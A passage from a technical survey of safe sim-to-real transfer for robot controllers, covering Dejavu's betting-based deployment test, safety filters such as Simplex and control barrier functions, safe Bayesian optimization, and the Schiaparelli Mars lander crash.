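Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, avoid the long product of ratios. They compare how often each combination of state and action occurs. Let $\mu$ be its frequency in the real recordings, $d_{\text{sim}}$ its frequency when the candidate runs in simulation, and $d_{\text{real}}$ its unknown frequency when the candidate runs on the robot. Then

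$$\frac{d_{\text{real}}}{\mu}=\frac{d_{\text{sim}}}{\mu}\times\frac{d_{\text{real}}}{d_{\text{sim}}}$$

A program can learn the first factor directly because it has samples of both frequencies. The second factor should be close to 1 if the simulator is good. The program estimates it from real transitions, using the rule that the candidate's visits to each state must match its arrivals there. It then applies this factor to the simulated rewards.

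The team tested this on a Kinova robot arm. People moved the arm by remote control to collect recordings, and the method predicted how well a conventional positioning controller would perform. Its mean squared error, averaged over ten locations, was about 62% lower than that of the simulator alone. Three methods that used the recordings without the simulator had errors about three times the simulator's.

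This is a good reason to combine the two sources when estimating performance. The method is not yet a safety test, because it provides no confidence interval. Katdare and colleagues also report that it has high variance and needs recordings that cover the relevant states and actions. In their simulated tests, accuracy fell significantly once the gap between the two environments exceeded 60%.

### Dejavu's test

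Tangri and Calliess's method, *Dejavu*, calculates the importance weights exactly instead of learning them, because both policies are programs whose action probabilities the team can look up.

1. **Train and freeze the candidate.** The candidate starts as a copy of the baseline and trains in simulation, with a penalty for moving too far from the baseline. The team then stops changing it.
2. **Record the baseline.** The baseline runs in the target environment.
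3. **Weight the real costs.** For each run $\tau$ of $H$ steps, the program calculates
$$X(\tau)=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\min(\rho_{0:t},\rho_{\max})\,c_t$$
where $\rho_{\max}$ is a cap, about 2.7 in the experiments.
4. **Calculate an upper bound.** $U_n$ is an upper bound on the average of $X$ after $n$ runs.
5. **Deploy, continue or refuse.** The candidate passes if
$$U_n+\frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\le d$$
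where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, and the second term allows for costs after the recording ends. Otherwise the team records more runs, until it reaches a data limit or has little prospect of a pass.

A candidate that passes becomes the new baseline, and the team starts recording again. If a candidate does not pass, the team can reuse the old recordings to test the next one.

The recordings and test results from the current baseline must not influence the candidate. If engineers see a refusal, adjust the simulator in response and test the next policy on the same recordings, they break this condition. A team can fit the randomization range to recordings, as DROPO does, only if it sets aside other recordings for the test.

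### The betting argument

An ordinary 95% bound is valid when the number of runs is fixed in advance. If a team checks it after every batch and stops at the first favourable result, the bound's real error rate can be much higher than 5%. Dejavu uses a bound that remains valid however often the team checks it.

Imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the candidate's average cost is at or above the limit. Divide $X$ by its largest possible value, $w_X$, to get a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the limit on the same scale, after subtracting the allowance for unrecorded costs. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before each run, the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda_n$, and the capital then becomes

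$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big)$$

A run that costs less than $m$ increases the capital, and a run that costs more reduces it. If the average cost is at or above the limit, the bets are fair at best, so the expected capital never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the capital *ever* reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the candidate passes when the capital reaches 20, and an unsafe candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing, no matter when the team checks.

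For example, if $m=1/51$ and no run has any cost, Dejavu's largest permitted stake, $1/(2(1-m))$, increases the capital by 1% per run, so the capital passes 20 after 302 runs. A single run with the highest possible cost would halve the capital, and recovering would take another 70 runs with zero cost.

A gambler who staked twice as much would need only 152 runs without a failure, the same number the $(1-p)^n$ rule gives. But one run at the highest cost would then reduce the gambler's capital to zero.

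### One error budget for many updates

A robot may receive updates for years, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy also needs a limit. In the experiments, Tangri and Calliess set this limit at 10%. They allow a 2.5% chance of error in the starting policy's test and divide the remaining 7.5% among all later tests.

A simple way to divide this budget is to give half to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many tests are run. The hundredth test would get only about a ten-thousandth of the budget, but because the data requirement depends on the logarithm of the allowance, it would need about 3.6 times as many runs as the first, other things being equal.

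Dejavu wastes less of the error budget because it reuses a passing test's allowance for the next test. If the candidate that passed was safe, the test made no error, so its allowance is still available. If the candidate was unsafe, further errors don't affect the guarantee, which concerns only whether any error ever occurs. In an unbroken series of passes, the allowance settles near 4.8%. Dejavu also reserves part of the budget for tests after a refusal, and fixes those shares before it collects any recordings from the current baseline.

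### What a poor simulator costs

The quantity $X$ contains real costs and the two policies' action probabilities, and nothing from the simulator. A poor simulator therefore cannot make the bound wrong, but it can produce a candidate that is unsafe or only just safe.

The important quantity is the *slack* $s$, the distance between the cost limit and the average of $X$, after the allowance for unrecorded costs. Let $\Gamma$ be $w_X$ minus the limit, with the same allowance added back. Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of runs before a pass is at least

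$$2\ln\frac1\alpha\cdot\frac{\Gamma}{s}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\Gamma/s=50$, this is about 300, which agrees with the betting example. They also prove an upper bound, which is about 600 here if the variance is small, but it assumes the gambler already knows the slack and the variance. A high variance can increase both figures.

One of their benchmarks shows how quickly the requirement grows. Its limit is 5, each run has 1,000 steps, a step costs at most 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The largest possible $X$ is about 272, so $\Gamma$ is about 267.

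| Candidate's real expected cost | Minimum expected runs, $\alpha=0.05$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 320 |
| 3 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 4.5 | 3,200 |
| 4.9 | 16,700 |

An optimistic simulator makes the later rows more likely, because a candidate with a simulated cost of 3 may have a real cost of 4.5. If the real cost is above 5, the candidate should not be certified however much data there is, and it can pass only through the error that $\alpha$ allows. Engineers can increase the slack by training with a stricter limit in simulation, but the policy will earn less reward.

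Simulated cost predictions could also reduce the variance, as a control variate does. Tangri and Calliess decided against this because it would triple the range of the statistic and at least double $\Gamma$.

### Results on three benchmarks

The experiments used 20 training runs per benchmark. Tangri and Calliess's "production" environment was a second simulator with different settings, so no one has yet tested the method on a physical robot.

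| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | run forward | reach a goal among hazards | cross a 4 × 4 grid |
| What costs 1 per step | speed above 3.21 m/s | entering a hazard | standing on an icy tile |
| Cost limit | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Changes in the target | stronger motor response, less damping | the same, plus a one-step delay | moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |
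| Data budget | 10 million steps | 10 million steps | 1 million steps |

At 50 steps per second, ten million steps would take a robot about 56 hours.

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with three methods. CPO (constrained policy optimization), which learns directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. HCPI (high-confidence policy improvement, 2015) stayed safe but hardly improved on the starting policy. SPiDR, which penalizes disagreement between simulators, was also safe but earned less than Dejavu.

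Dejavu kept the rate of unsafe deployments within its allowed limit on all three benchmarks and collected more reward than the other safe methods. PointGoal is the most relevant benchmark here because its training simulator had no delay. However, 20 runs are too few to confirm a 10% error rate, since even 20 runs without an error would be compatible with a true rate of 14%.

The comparison with SPiDR also depends on whether tuning trials count as data. The official totals show no target data for SPiDR, but they exclude tuning trials for every method, and the team chose SPiDR's penalty weight by running policies in the target environment. Without those trials, SPiDR might have been less safe or earned less reward. However, SPiDR can train a policy for a robot that has no baseline, which Dejavu cannot do.

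### When the cap hides costs

Dejavu's guarantee assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. The team can check this with the *retained mass*, the average weight after capping, which is 1 if the cap never takes effect. In the experiments it averaged 0.80 for HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 for PointGoal and 0.98 for IcyLake, so the assumption did not strictly hold in any of the three.

The paper also limits how much cost the cap can hide:

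$$\text{hidden cost}\;\le\;c_{\max}\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t(1-\varrho_t)$$

where $\varrho_t$ is the retained mass at step $t$. If the averages above applied at every step, the hidden cost could be as high as 20 for HalfCheetahVelocity, 8 for PointGoal and 1.3 for IcyLake. Their cost limits are 5, 8 and 1.4. These are worst cases, in which all the lost weight falls on steps with the maximum cost. The true amounts were probably much smaller, since the deployed policies did turn out to be safe. But that is an experimental result, and the theorem does not guarantee it for these runs.

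A team could add the hidden-cost limit to the test, with an allowance for error in estimating the retained mass. On HalfCheetahVelocity, the test would then probably have rejected every candidate. Raising the cap would lose less weight but require more data. Raising it from 2.7 to about 148 would increase the minimum number of runs roughly 55-fold.

The allowance for unrecorded costs has a similar gap. For IcyLake's 100-step runs, the published formula gives an allowance of 36.6, which is above the limit of 1.4, so no candidate could pass. Presumably the team counted no cost after a run ends.

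### Actions the baseline never takes

The braking robot's baseline drives at 1.5 metres per second and its candidate at 4. If neither ever chooses the other's speed, every recorded action has a weight of zero. The weighted cost is then zero in every run, so the gambler's capital grows and an unsafe candidate passes.

Assuming that weights stay below a cap does not exclude this case, because zero is below any cap. The proof also needs the baseline to have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. A retained mass of zero would expose the problem, so a team should check the retained mass before accepting a pass. Missing actions were harmless in the 2015 tests because they led to an underestimate of reward, but an underestimate of cost could let an unsafe policy pass.

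Many hand-tuned controllers always respond to the same situation in the same way. To use Dejavu with one, engineers would have to add random variation and confirm that the controller was still safe.

Even then, each update can change the policy only a little. Suppose the baseline's speed commands vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, and the candidate's average command is 0.0045 metres per second higher at every step. If the logarithms of the weights are roughly normally distributed, capping the weights at 2.7 removes about 29% of their total by step 1,000. At that rate, raising the speed from 1.5 to 4 metres per second would take more than 500 successful updates, each with several hundred new recordings. In a ten-step task, each update could be ten times as large for the same loss of weight.

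Dejavu is therefore best suited to gradually improving a robot already in service, and is of little use for replacing a cautious controller with a very different policy in one step.

### Changing conditions and rare disasters

Dejavu also assumes that runs are independent and that the target environment stays the same. A certificate for one robot may not apply to another with worn brakes, or to the same robot a year later. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run continuously without resets and change over time, and they leave both problems to future work.

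The cost limit applies to an average, which is reasonable for brief speeding or minor contact. If a single crash would kill someone, the limit has to be very low, which requires more data. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, the limit is one crash in a thousand runs, and the cap is 2.7, then a candidate that never crashes would need at least 16,300 baseline runs to pass with $\alpha=0.05$, ignoring discounting. Testing the candidate directly would take about 3,000 runs without a crash.

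For a fleet in daily service, 16,300 recordings may be easy to collect. But "safe" here means only that the baseline meets the same limit, and a baseline that barely met it would crash about 16 times on average during those runs.

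## Can the first real run be made safe without knowing that the policy is?

Reweighted recordings, like the other substitutes for a real trial, are meant to show before deployment that a candidate policy is safe. Engineers can also accept that they do not know whether the policy is safe, and limit what it can do. They can add a *safety filter*, which overrides the policy's action when it could lead to an unsafe state. Or they can start the real robot with a setting they know is safe and change it in small steps.

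### A simple controller that can take over

The *Simplex architecture* pairs a complex controller, here the neural-network policy, with a simpler safety controller that engineers have verified. The policy normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the safety controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting such systems from malware, describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among its uses. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) combines a learned controller with a conventional fallback in this way.

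Nobody has to verify the complex controller, and engineers can replace it while the machine is in service. The new policy can differ completely from the old one, whereas Dejavu requires the two to behave similarly.

However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects the machine only from faults in the complex controller, not from a sticking brake or a floor more slippery than the designers allowed for.

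### A filter for the braking robot

Suppose the braking robot from the earlier examples can measure its speed $v$ and the distance $D$ to the nearest obstacle. A Simplex filter lets the policy drive until

$$D \le \frac{v^2}{2 f_{\min}\, g}$$

and then applies the brakes fully. Here $f_{\min}$ is the lowest friction coefficient that the engineers consider possible. If it is 0.3, a robot moving at 4 metres per second starts to brake 2.72 metres from the obstacle.

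This rule does not depend on the policy. Even a badly trained network that always commands full speed cannot cause a collision, as long as the friction is at least 0.3, the brakes act immediately and the measurements are correct.

On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the robot needs 4.08 metres to stop. The filter still starts braking 2.72 metres from the obstacle, so the robot hits it at about 2.3 metres per second. Even with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a brake delay of 0.2 seconds would make the robot hit the obstacle at about 2.2 metres per second. The filter therefore needs a correct bound on the target's behaviour, but not a correct model of the policy.

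This is a weaker requirement than coverage. The engineers need a lower limit on friction and an upper limit on the delay, and they can get both from brake tests without running the policy. They do not need a simulator that reproduces the robot's motion.

As in worst-case training, more caution reduces performance. To allow for friction of 0.2 and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the filter would have to start braking 4.88 metres before every obstacle.

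### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction than a Simplex filter, which switches abruptly from no intervention to full braking. This function of the state, $h$, is zero or positive in a chosen safe set and negative outside it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, treats safety as *invariance*, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

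For the braking robot, a suitable function is the distance left over after an emergency stop on the worst floor:

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2 f_{\min}\, g}$$

The defining condition is that in every state of the safe set, some available action satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. At each moment, the filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies this inequality.

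Suppose $\alpha(h)=2h$, with $h$ in metres and time in seconds, and the policy commands a constant 4 metres per second. The filter begins to brake very gently 4.72 metres from the obstacle. If the robot is still moving at full speed 4 metres from the obstacle, the filter requires a deceleration of about 1.1 metres per second squared, roughly a third of the maximum possible on the worst floor.

The same function shows exactly when the protection fails. On a floor with true friction $f$, full braking gives

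$$\dot h = -v + \frac{v \cdot f g}{f_{\min}\, g} = v\left(\frac{f}{f_{\min}} - 1\right)$$

If $f$ is at least $f_{\min}$, this is never negative, so full braking preserves the margin. If $f$ is smaller, the margin shrinks even under full braking.

Small errors in the bound do only limited damage. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a set somewhat larger than the intended one. For example, if the true friction is 0.29, the robot overshoots by about 9 centimetres, which a small safety margin would absorb.

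Engineers can also include the disturbance in the condition. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, use a version for systems that move in discrete steps. If $F(s,a,w)$ is the next state after action $a$ and disturbance $w$, and $\mathcal W$ is the set of disturbances that the designers allow for, they require

$$\max_a \min_{w\in\mathcal W} h\big(F(s,a,w)\big) \ge \beta\big(h(s)\big)$$

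With $\beta(h)=0.9h$, the margin $h$ can fall by at most 10% per step, even under the worst disturbance in $\mathcal W$. A disturbance outside $\mathcal W$ can still break the guarantee.

The braking robot's function follows from school physics, but there is no general recipe for finding one for a walking robot.

### Computing where safety is still possible

*Reachability analysis* calculates the largest possible safe set. Engineers first define a failure set, such as all states in which the robot touches an obstacle, and a safety margin $\ell(s)$ that is positive outside it. They then compute the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which no sequence of actions is guaranteed to avoid failure. A robot moving at 4 metres per second, 2 metres from a wall on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, is in the tube before it hits the wall because it cannot stop in time.

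The calculation uses a value function $V$, the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible against the worst disturbances:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a\min_{w\in\mathcal W} V\big(F(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}$$

A state is therefore only as safe as the smaller of its current margin and the best margin the robot can maintain from the next step onwards. A perfect filter would let the policy take any action that keeps $V$ positive.

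This is practical only for small systems. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard methods can handle five or six state variables, while an accurate model of a drone needs 12 and a legged robot 30 to 50. The limit arises because these methods divide the state space into a grid. With 100 points per variable, six variables already give a trillion points, and 36 give $10^{72}$.

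For more complex robots, researchers either simplify the model or train a neural network to approximate $V$. *ISAACS* (2022) trains a safety controller in simulation against an adversary that tries to make it fail. The learned backup policy in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* uses a similar learned safety estimate. These approximations make filters possible for such robots, but the formal guarantee no longer applies automatically.

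### Filters on legged robots

Nguyen and colleagues extended the ISAACS approach to two four-legged robots. In training, an adversary applies forces of up to 50 newtons to the simulated robot's body, which stand for real pushes and for errors in the simulator. During operation, the filter works as follows:

1. It simulates the policy's proposed action from the robot's current state.
2. It continues the simulation with the learned safety controller in charge and the learned adversary attacking throughout.
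3. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the real robot carries out the policy's action.
4. Otherwise the safety controller takes over.

The team then had people tug the robots, and walked one of them, the Spirit S40, over irregular terrain that was not used in training. The comparison filter in the table uses only the learned value and runs no simulations during operation.

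| Runs without a fall | Simulating filter | Value-only filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit S40, tugs | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Spirit S40, irregular terrain | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Unitree Go2, tugs | 8 of 10 | not tested | 0 of 10 |

Many of the tugs exceeded 50 newtons. The S40 withstood 53 of 56, and the weakest tug in a failed run peaked at 52.7 newtons. The Go2 stayed up in all five runs in which the force remained within the bound, and fell only at about twice the bound or more. With the filter, successful runs over irregular terrain took 41 seconds on average, compared with 16 without it.

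These are good results for a filter trained only in simulation. However, the Go2's built-in walking controller also stayed up in 7 of 10 runs, although the tugs in those 7 runs were weaker on average. Five runs without a fall are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The same experiments tested domain randomization directly. A safety policy trained with randomized disturbances withstood only 43 newtons at its weakest angle, compared with about 100 for one trained against the adversary. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the chance of randomly sampling the worst disturbance falls exponentially as the number of disturbance variables grows.

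In simulation, the filter kept the robot safe in 84% of 1,000 runs under random disturbances, but in only 3% when the team trained a new adversary specifically to defeat the finished filter. The adversary that the filter simulates during operation is therefore not the worst one, and withstanding it in simulation does not prove that an action is safe. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method should not be in "sole charge of a truly safety-critical system".

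*MAGICS* (2024) improves the training procedure and reports greater robustness than ISAACS when a person tugs a Go2. *Shield-Loco* (2026) plans a Go2's next five footsteps three times a second to avoid stepping on phones, packages or cables.

A filter can also have its own sim-to-real gap. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) trained six filters in simulation to keep a walking Unitree G1 humanoid away from obstacles. Each filter used a camera, a laser scanner (LiDAR) or both. The filters adjusted the robot's speed and direction, while its built-in controller kept it balanced. In tests on the real robot, Li placed a bin in its path in ten arrangements.

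| Filter, without a world model | Collisions in simulation | Real collisions, trained only in simulation | Real collisions, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 10 of 10 | – |
| Camera | 30% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 20% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The simulated and real courses differed, so the columns are not directly comparable. Still, the camera filter missed most of the real obstacles. A filter that used both sensors did better, with 2 collisions in 10, but the true collision rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. Li fine-tuned the filters on 157 recordings of a person steering the real robot by remote control. These recordings are much safer to collect than trials of an unproven policy. They improved the filters but did not make them reliable.

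A filter of this kind therefore needs validation, just as the policy does. Validating the filter is easier than validating the policy when the filter is a short formula with one measured constant, like the braking rule, but just as hard when it is another neural network trained in the same simulator.

### Recognizing unfamiliar conditions

Since a filter depends on its bound, it helps to have an alarm for when the real robot leaves the conditions the bound covers. Disagreement among UARL's critics could serve as one. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses a similar idea when training a filter in a learned world model. It scores how unfamiliar each imagined state is and ends the imagined run once the score passes a threshold, so the filter does not learn from predictions the data cannot support.

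*λ-Reachability* (2026) tests whether a safety value learned in simulation can predict failures on a real G1. The team pushed the robot in one test and threw balls at it in the other. A short look-ahead worked best when the prediction relied on the robot's noisy internal sensors, because a long one requires the future to be more predictable than it usually is in practice. A longer look-ahead was useful when a motion-capture system tracked the ball.

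An alarm also has to come early enough for the robot to avoid the failure. The braking robot could compare its measured deceleration with the 2.94 metres per second squared that a floor with friction 0.3 can provide. On a floor with friction 0.2, it would detect the problem as soon as it braked hard. But if it is travelling at 4 metres per second and first brakes hard 2.72 metres from an obstacle, the alarm comes too late to prevent a collision.

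It would help if the robot tested its brakes with a hard stop at 1 metre per second before accelerating. At that speed, it can stop within 26 centimetres even with a friction coefficient of 0.2. The test measures grip only on the floor the robot has just crossed, so it would not detect a wet patch further on.

### When stopping is not safe

The braking robot is an easy case because it is safe once it stops, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, describes Auto GCAS, an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it upwards. The monitor must trigger the manoeuvre while there is still enough height to complete it, so the decision depends on a bound on how the aircraft responds, much as the braking rule depends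 on friction.

If no single manoeuvre is always safe, the system can keep a recently checked escape plan ready. Before it accepts a new command, it calculates whether the backup controller could still reach safety afterwards. If not, it rejects the command and follows the last plan that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that with these checks, the backup controller can be used without being verified beforehand. In one case study, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft, and the checks provably prevent collisions even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. As with the other filters, the proof applies to real aircraft only if they respond as the check assumes.

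Stopping can be dangerous for legged robots too. Oh and colleagues had a Go2 jump across a 25-centimetre gap while an ordinary walking policy proposed the actions. With a filter that only avoided failure, the robot stayed safe in 85.6% of 1,000 simulated runs but crossed and landed safely in only 0.7%. With their own filter, which also requires that the robot can still reach the far side and remain safe there, it succeeded in 86.9% of runs, so about one in eight still failed. They showed the real robot making a successful jump but did not report how many real trials they ran. They also note that the filter's formal guarantees do not automatically extend to learned values.

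In all these cases, the fallback has to work in the target environment. Engineers can often test it separately, or choose a controller already used there. If nobody has operated the machine before, the fallback is as untested as the policy.

### Moving only to settings predicted safe

Engineers who can accept some trials may prefer to approach the limit gradually. One way is *Bayesian optimization*, which BayRn uses to pick its next randomization settings from earlier results. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied a safe version, SafeOpt, to a drone. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to safety measures that are separate from performance.

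Let $\theta$ stand for the controller's settings and $g(\theta)$ for a safety score that must not fall below zero, such as the closest distance to an obstacle minus the required distance.

1. The engineers supply at least one setting that they know is safe.
2. The robot runs with it, and sensors measure its performance and safety score.
3. A statistical model called a *Gaussian process* predicts the score of every other setting, with a mean $\mu(\theta)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(\theta)$. The uncertainty grows with distance from the settings already tried.
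4. The program treats a setting as safe only if $\mu(\theta)-2\sigma(\theta)\ge 0$.
5. Among these, it considers settings that might perform best or might reveal more safe settings. It tries the one about which it is most uncertain, then updates the model.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two settings of a real drone's position controller in this way. They deliberately included settings in the search range that would certainly have crashed the drone. In 30 trials, performance never fell below the minimum level that served as the safety threshold in this experiment. In a second experiment, with a different controller, the method eventually tried an unsafe setting when run without its safety constraint.

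The caution comes from assumptions about how smoothly performance changes with the settings, which the engineers fix before the first trial. In the drone experiment, they assumed that changing a setting by 0.05 to 0.1 could greatly alter performance. If the robot has tried one setting and measured its score without noise, then under the drone's model a setting 0.01 away counts as safe if that score is at least 0.64 times the typical size of scores. For a setting 0.05 away, the score must be at least 3.6 times that size, so the program will usually take a smaller step first.

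If the engineers had assumed that performance changes ten times as gradually, a score of 0.33 would be enough to allow the larger step. If performance actually changes quickly, that step could crash the drone. Safety therefore depends on the smoothness assumption here, much as it depends on the friction bound in a filter. The assumption is least plausible where behaviour changes abruptly, for example when a tyre loses its grip.

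In theory, the guarantee covers the whole series of trials, but the fixed factor of 2 roughly limits the risk in each trial separately. The method is also practical for only about ten settings, so it cannot tune all the weights of a neural network. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) addresses conditions that change between trials when a safe backup controller is available.

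### Choosing among policies trained in simulation

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) extends safe Bayesian optimization to larger policies. Its program chooses from a collection of finished policies instead of adjusting a policy's weights on the real robot.

In one task, a robot arm hits a hockey puck so that it stops at a target without coming within 10 centimetres of the table's edge. The program divides the table into cells and searches for policies that send the puck to each cell. It tests every policy in simulators with different friction and, for each cell, keeps the one with the best worst-case safety score. On the real robot, it starts from these scores and corrects them after each shot. It considers only policies whose predicted safety score, minus a multiple of the uncertainty, is above the safety limit.

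The team ran the real experiment eight times with 15 shots each and compared SafeAPT with three alternatives.

| Method | Average violations in 15 real shots |
|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 |
| Same collection, trusting the simulated safety scores | 4.4 |
| Collection trained with a single friction value | 3.0 |
| Direct optimization of the policy's parameters | 0.7 |

The policies in the second row had the best worst-case scores across the randomized simulators, yet they broke the limit in almost a third of real shots when the program did not correct those scores with real data. Varied training also mattered, since SafeAPT did much worse with a single simulated friction value.

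SafeAPT's 120 real shots without a violation are strong evidence for this task, where a misplaced puck did no harm. In simulation, however, it broke the limit five times in 300 trials with an arm and once in 300 with the hockey task. The method assumes that the real dynamics lie within a known set, which is the coverage assumption again. Its bound on the risk also holds only if the Gaussian process is accurate. If the program subtracts two standard deviations, the bound is 2.3% per trial. Over 15 independent trials at that risk, the chance of at least one violation would be 29%.

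Kaushik and colleagues suggest space and deep-sea missions as applications, because a small mistake there can end the mission. But the first real run relies on simulation alone, and such a mission may allow only one run.

### Adapting after transfer

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, let the policy itself continue to learn on the real robot. Training in randomized simulators produces a policy and a critic that predicts unsafe events. On the real robot, the program reduces the predicted cost whenever it is too high and otherwise improves the reward. It also adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most in simulation:

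$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\rho_i-\tilde\rho_i)^2$$

Here $\tilde\rho_i$ is a weight after simulated training, $\rho_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ measures how strongly that weight affects the policy's actions. The penalty helps the policy keep its general skills and limits how far the robot's exploration can stray.

The team tested the method on a KUKA arm in batches of ten runs. In a grasping task, 100 runs of adaptation raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, averaged over five training runs, and the average cost after adaptation was zero. In a reaching task, policies that were adapted only to increase reward overshot their targets, hit the joint limits and did not recover.

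These figures describe costs, and the team does not report how many unsafe events occurred during adaptation. Some probably occurred, because the simulation-trained policy reached joint limits on some targets before it adapted. The arm could tolerate this because the program stopped each run at limits set inside the safe range. The method also assumes that real changes stay within the randomization ranges, and it cannot detect when they do not.

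| Method | Needed before the first real trial | Unsafe events in real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | a setting known to be safe, and a smoothness assumption | none in 30 |
| Kaushik and colleagues | a set that contains the real dynamics, and an accurate statistical model | none in 120 |
| Josifovski and colleagues | a trained policy and cost critic, and ranges that contain the real conditions | not counted |

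Cautious trial relaxes the ban on testing in the target environment, because every method in the table learns about the real robot by running settings or policies that nobody has tried in that environment before. This is reasonable if an early mistake breaks a propeller, but not if it injures a patient or destroys the only prototype.

A filter can reduce the risk of those first trials if engineers have a bound they trust. The braking robot could start at 1 metre per second with a filter that assumes friction of only 0.1, so it would brake about half a metre before an obstacle. The engineers could then raise the speed and relax the bound as hard stops reveal how much grip that floor provides.

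## What have engineers and regulators accepted in place of a test?

A Mars lander has only one attempt at entering the atmosphere, and it cannot start slowly and speed up as its engineers gain confidence. Space agencies have sent landers anyway, and fusion researchers have let a neural network control a real plasma after training it only in simulation.

These projects used varied simulation either to check a controller or to train one. Engineers designed the Mars machines' controllers by hand, then checked the finished designs in many randomly varied simulators, a method called a *Monte Carlo* check. In the fusion projects, engineers used the varied simulators to train the controller, as in domain randomization.

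### Schiaparelli's parachute

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the Schiaparelli lander to Mars in 2016 to demonstrate a landing before a larger mission planned for 2020. The lander hit the ground at about 150 metres per second. Tolker-Nielsen (2017) explains the crash in *ExoMars 2016*, the public version of the inquiry's report.

Before the flight, engineers could check the whole descent with only one tool, a simulator that combined models of the atmosphere, parachute, sensors, radar and thrusters. They varied the main parameters of each model at random and used the spread of results to set their safety margins. The inquiry calls this approach state of the art but warns that "one mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything".

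The engineers also had a test bench with copies of the lander's electronics. It could not feed artificial motion to the gyroscopes, so the engineers never tested the complete control loop with the gyroscopes in it. Both the bench and the simulator left out how a parachute sways and how its open area pulses as it inflates.

The failure developed as follows:

1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure.
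2. The gyroscope unit raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth. The software's estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which meant almost upside down.
3. The radar correctly measured the distance to the ground. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the calculated altitude was far below ground.
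4. The software detected a conflict between the radar and its other estimates. After five seconds it used the radar anyway, as instructed, because landing without it was impossible. The instructions did not allow for an error in the orientation.
5. Because the altitude was negative, the software released the parachute and switched off the thrusters after three seconds. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up.

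The parachute opened at Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07, but the simulations did not cover the fast swinging because they left out a physical effect. According to the inquiry, the pulsing of the parachute's area could by itself explain the swinging. The simulator had no parameter for this pulsing, so more random draws would not have helped.

Information from outside the simulator would have revealed the problem. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran its own, more detailed parachute model, and in a substantial number of runs the motion exceeded the gyroscopes' limit. NASA's earlier wind-tunnel tests and flights had also shown motion that violent. The inquiry therefore recommended asking JPL to review the parachute model for the next mission. An independent simulator is useful because another team is less likely to have left out the same effect.

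A real test can also miss the problem. ESA's project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but the inquiry concluded that it would not have revealed the fault. The parachute would have opened below the speed of sound, where the violent motion does not occur.

The simulations gave one warning before the flight, when some runs produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second. The engineers added a margin, which proved too small, and did not investigate what would happen if several unfavourable conditions coincided. The inquiry recommended adding a worst-case analysis to the random runs. It also proposed a very simple stress test, in which a force of changing size and direction pulls on the simulated lander. This force resembles the random forces Valassakis and colleagues used in training.

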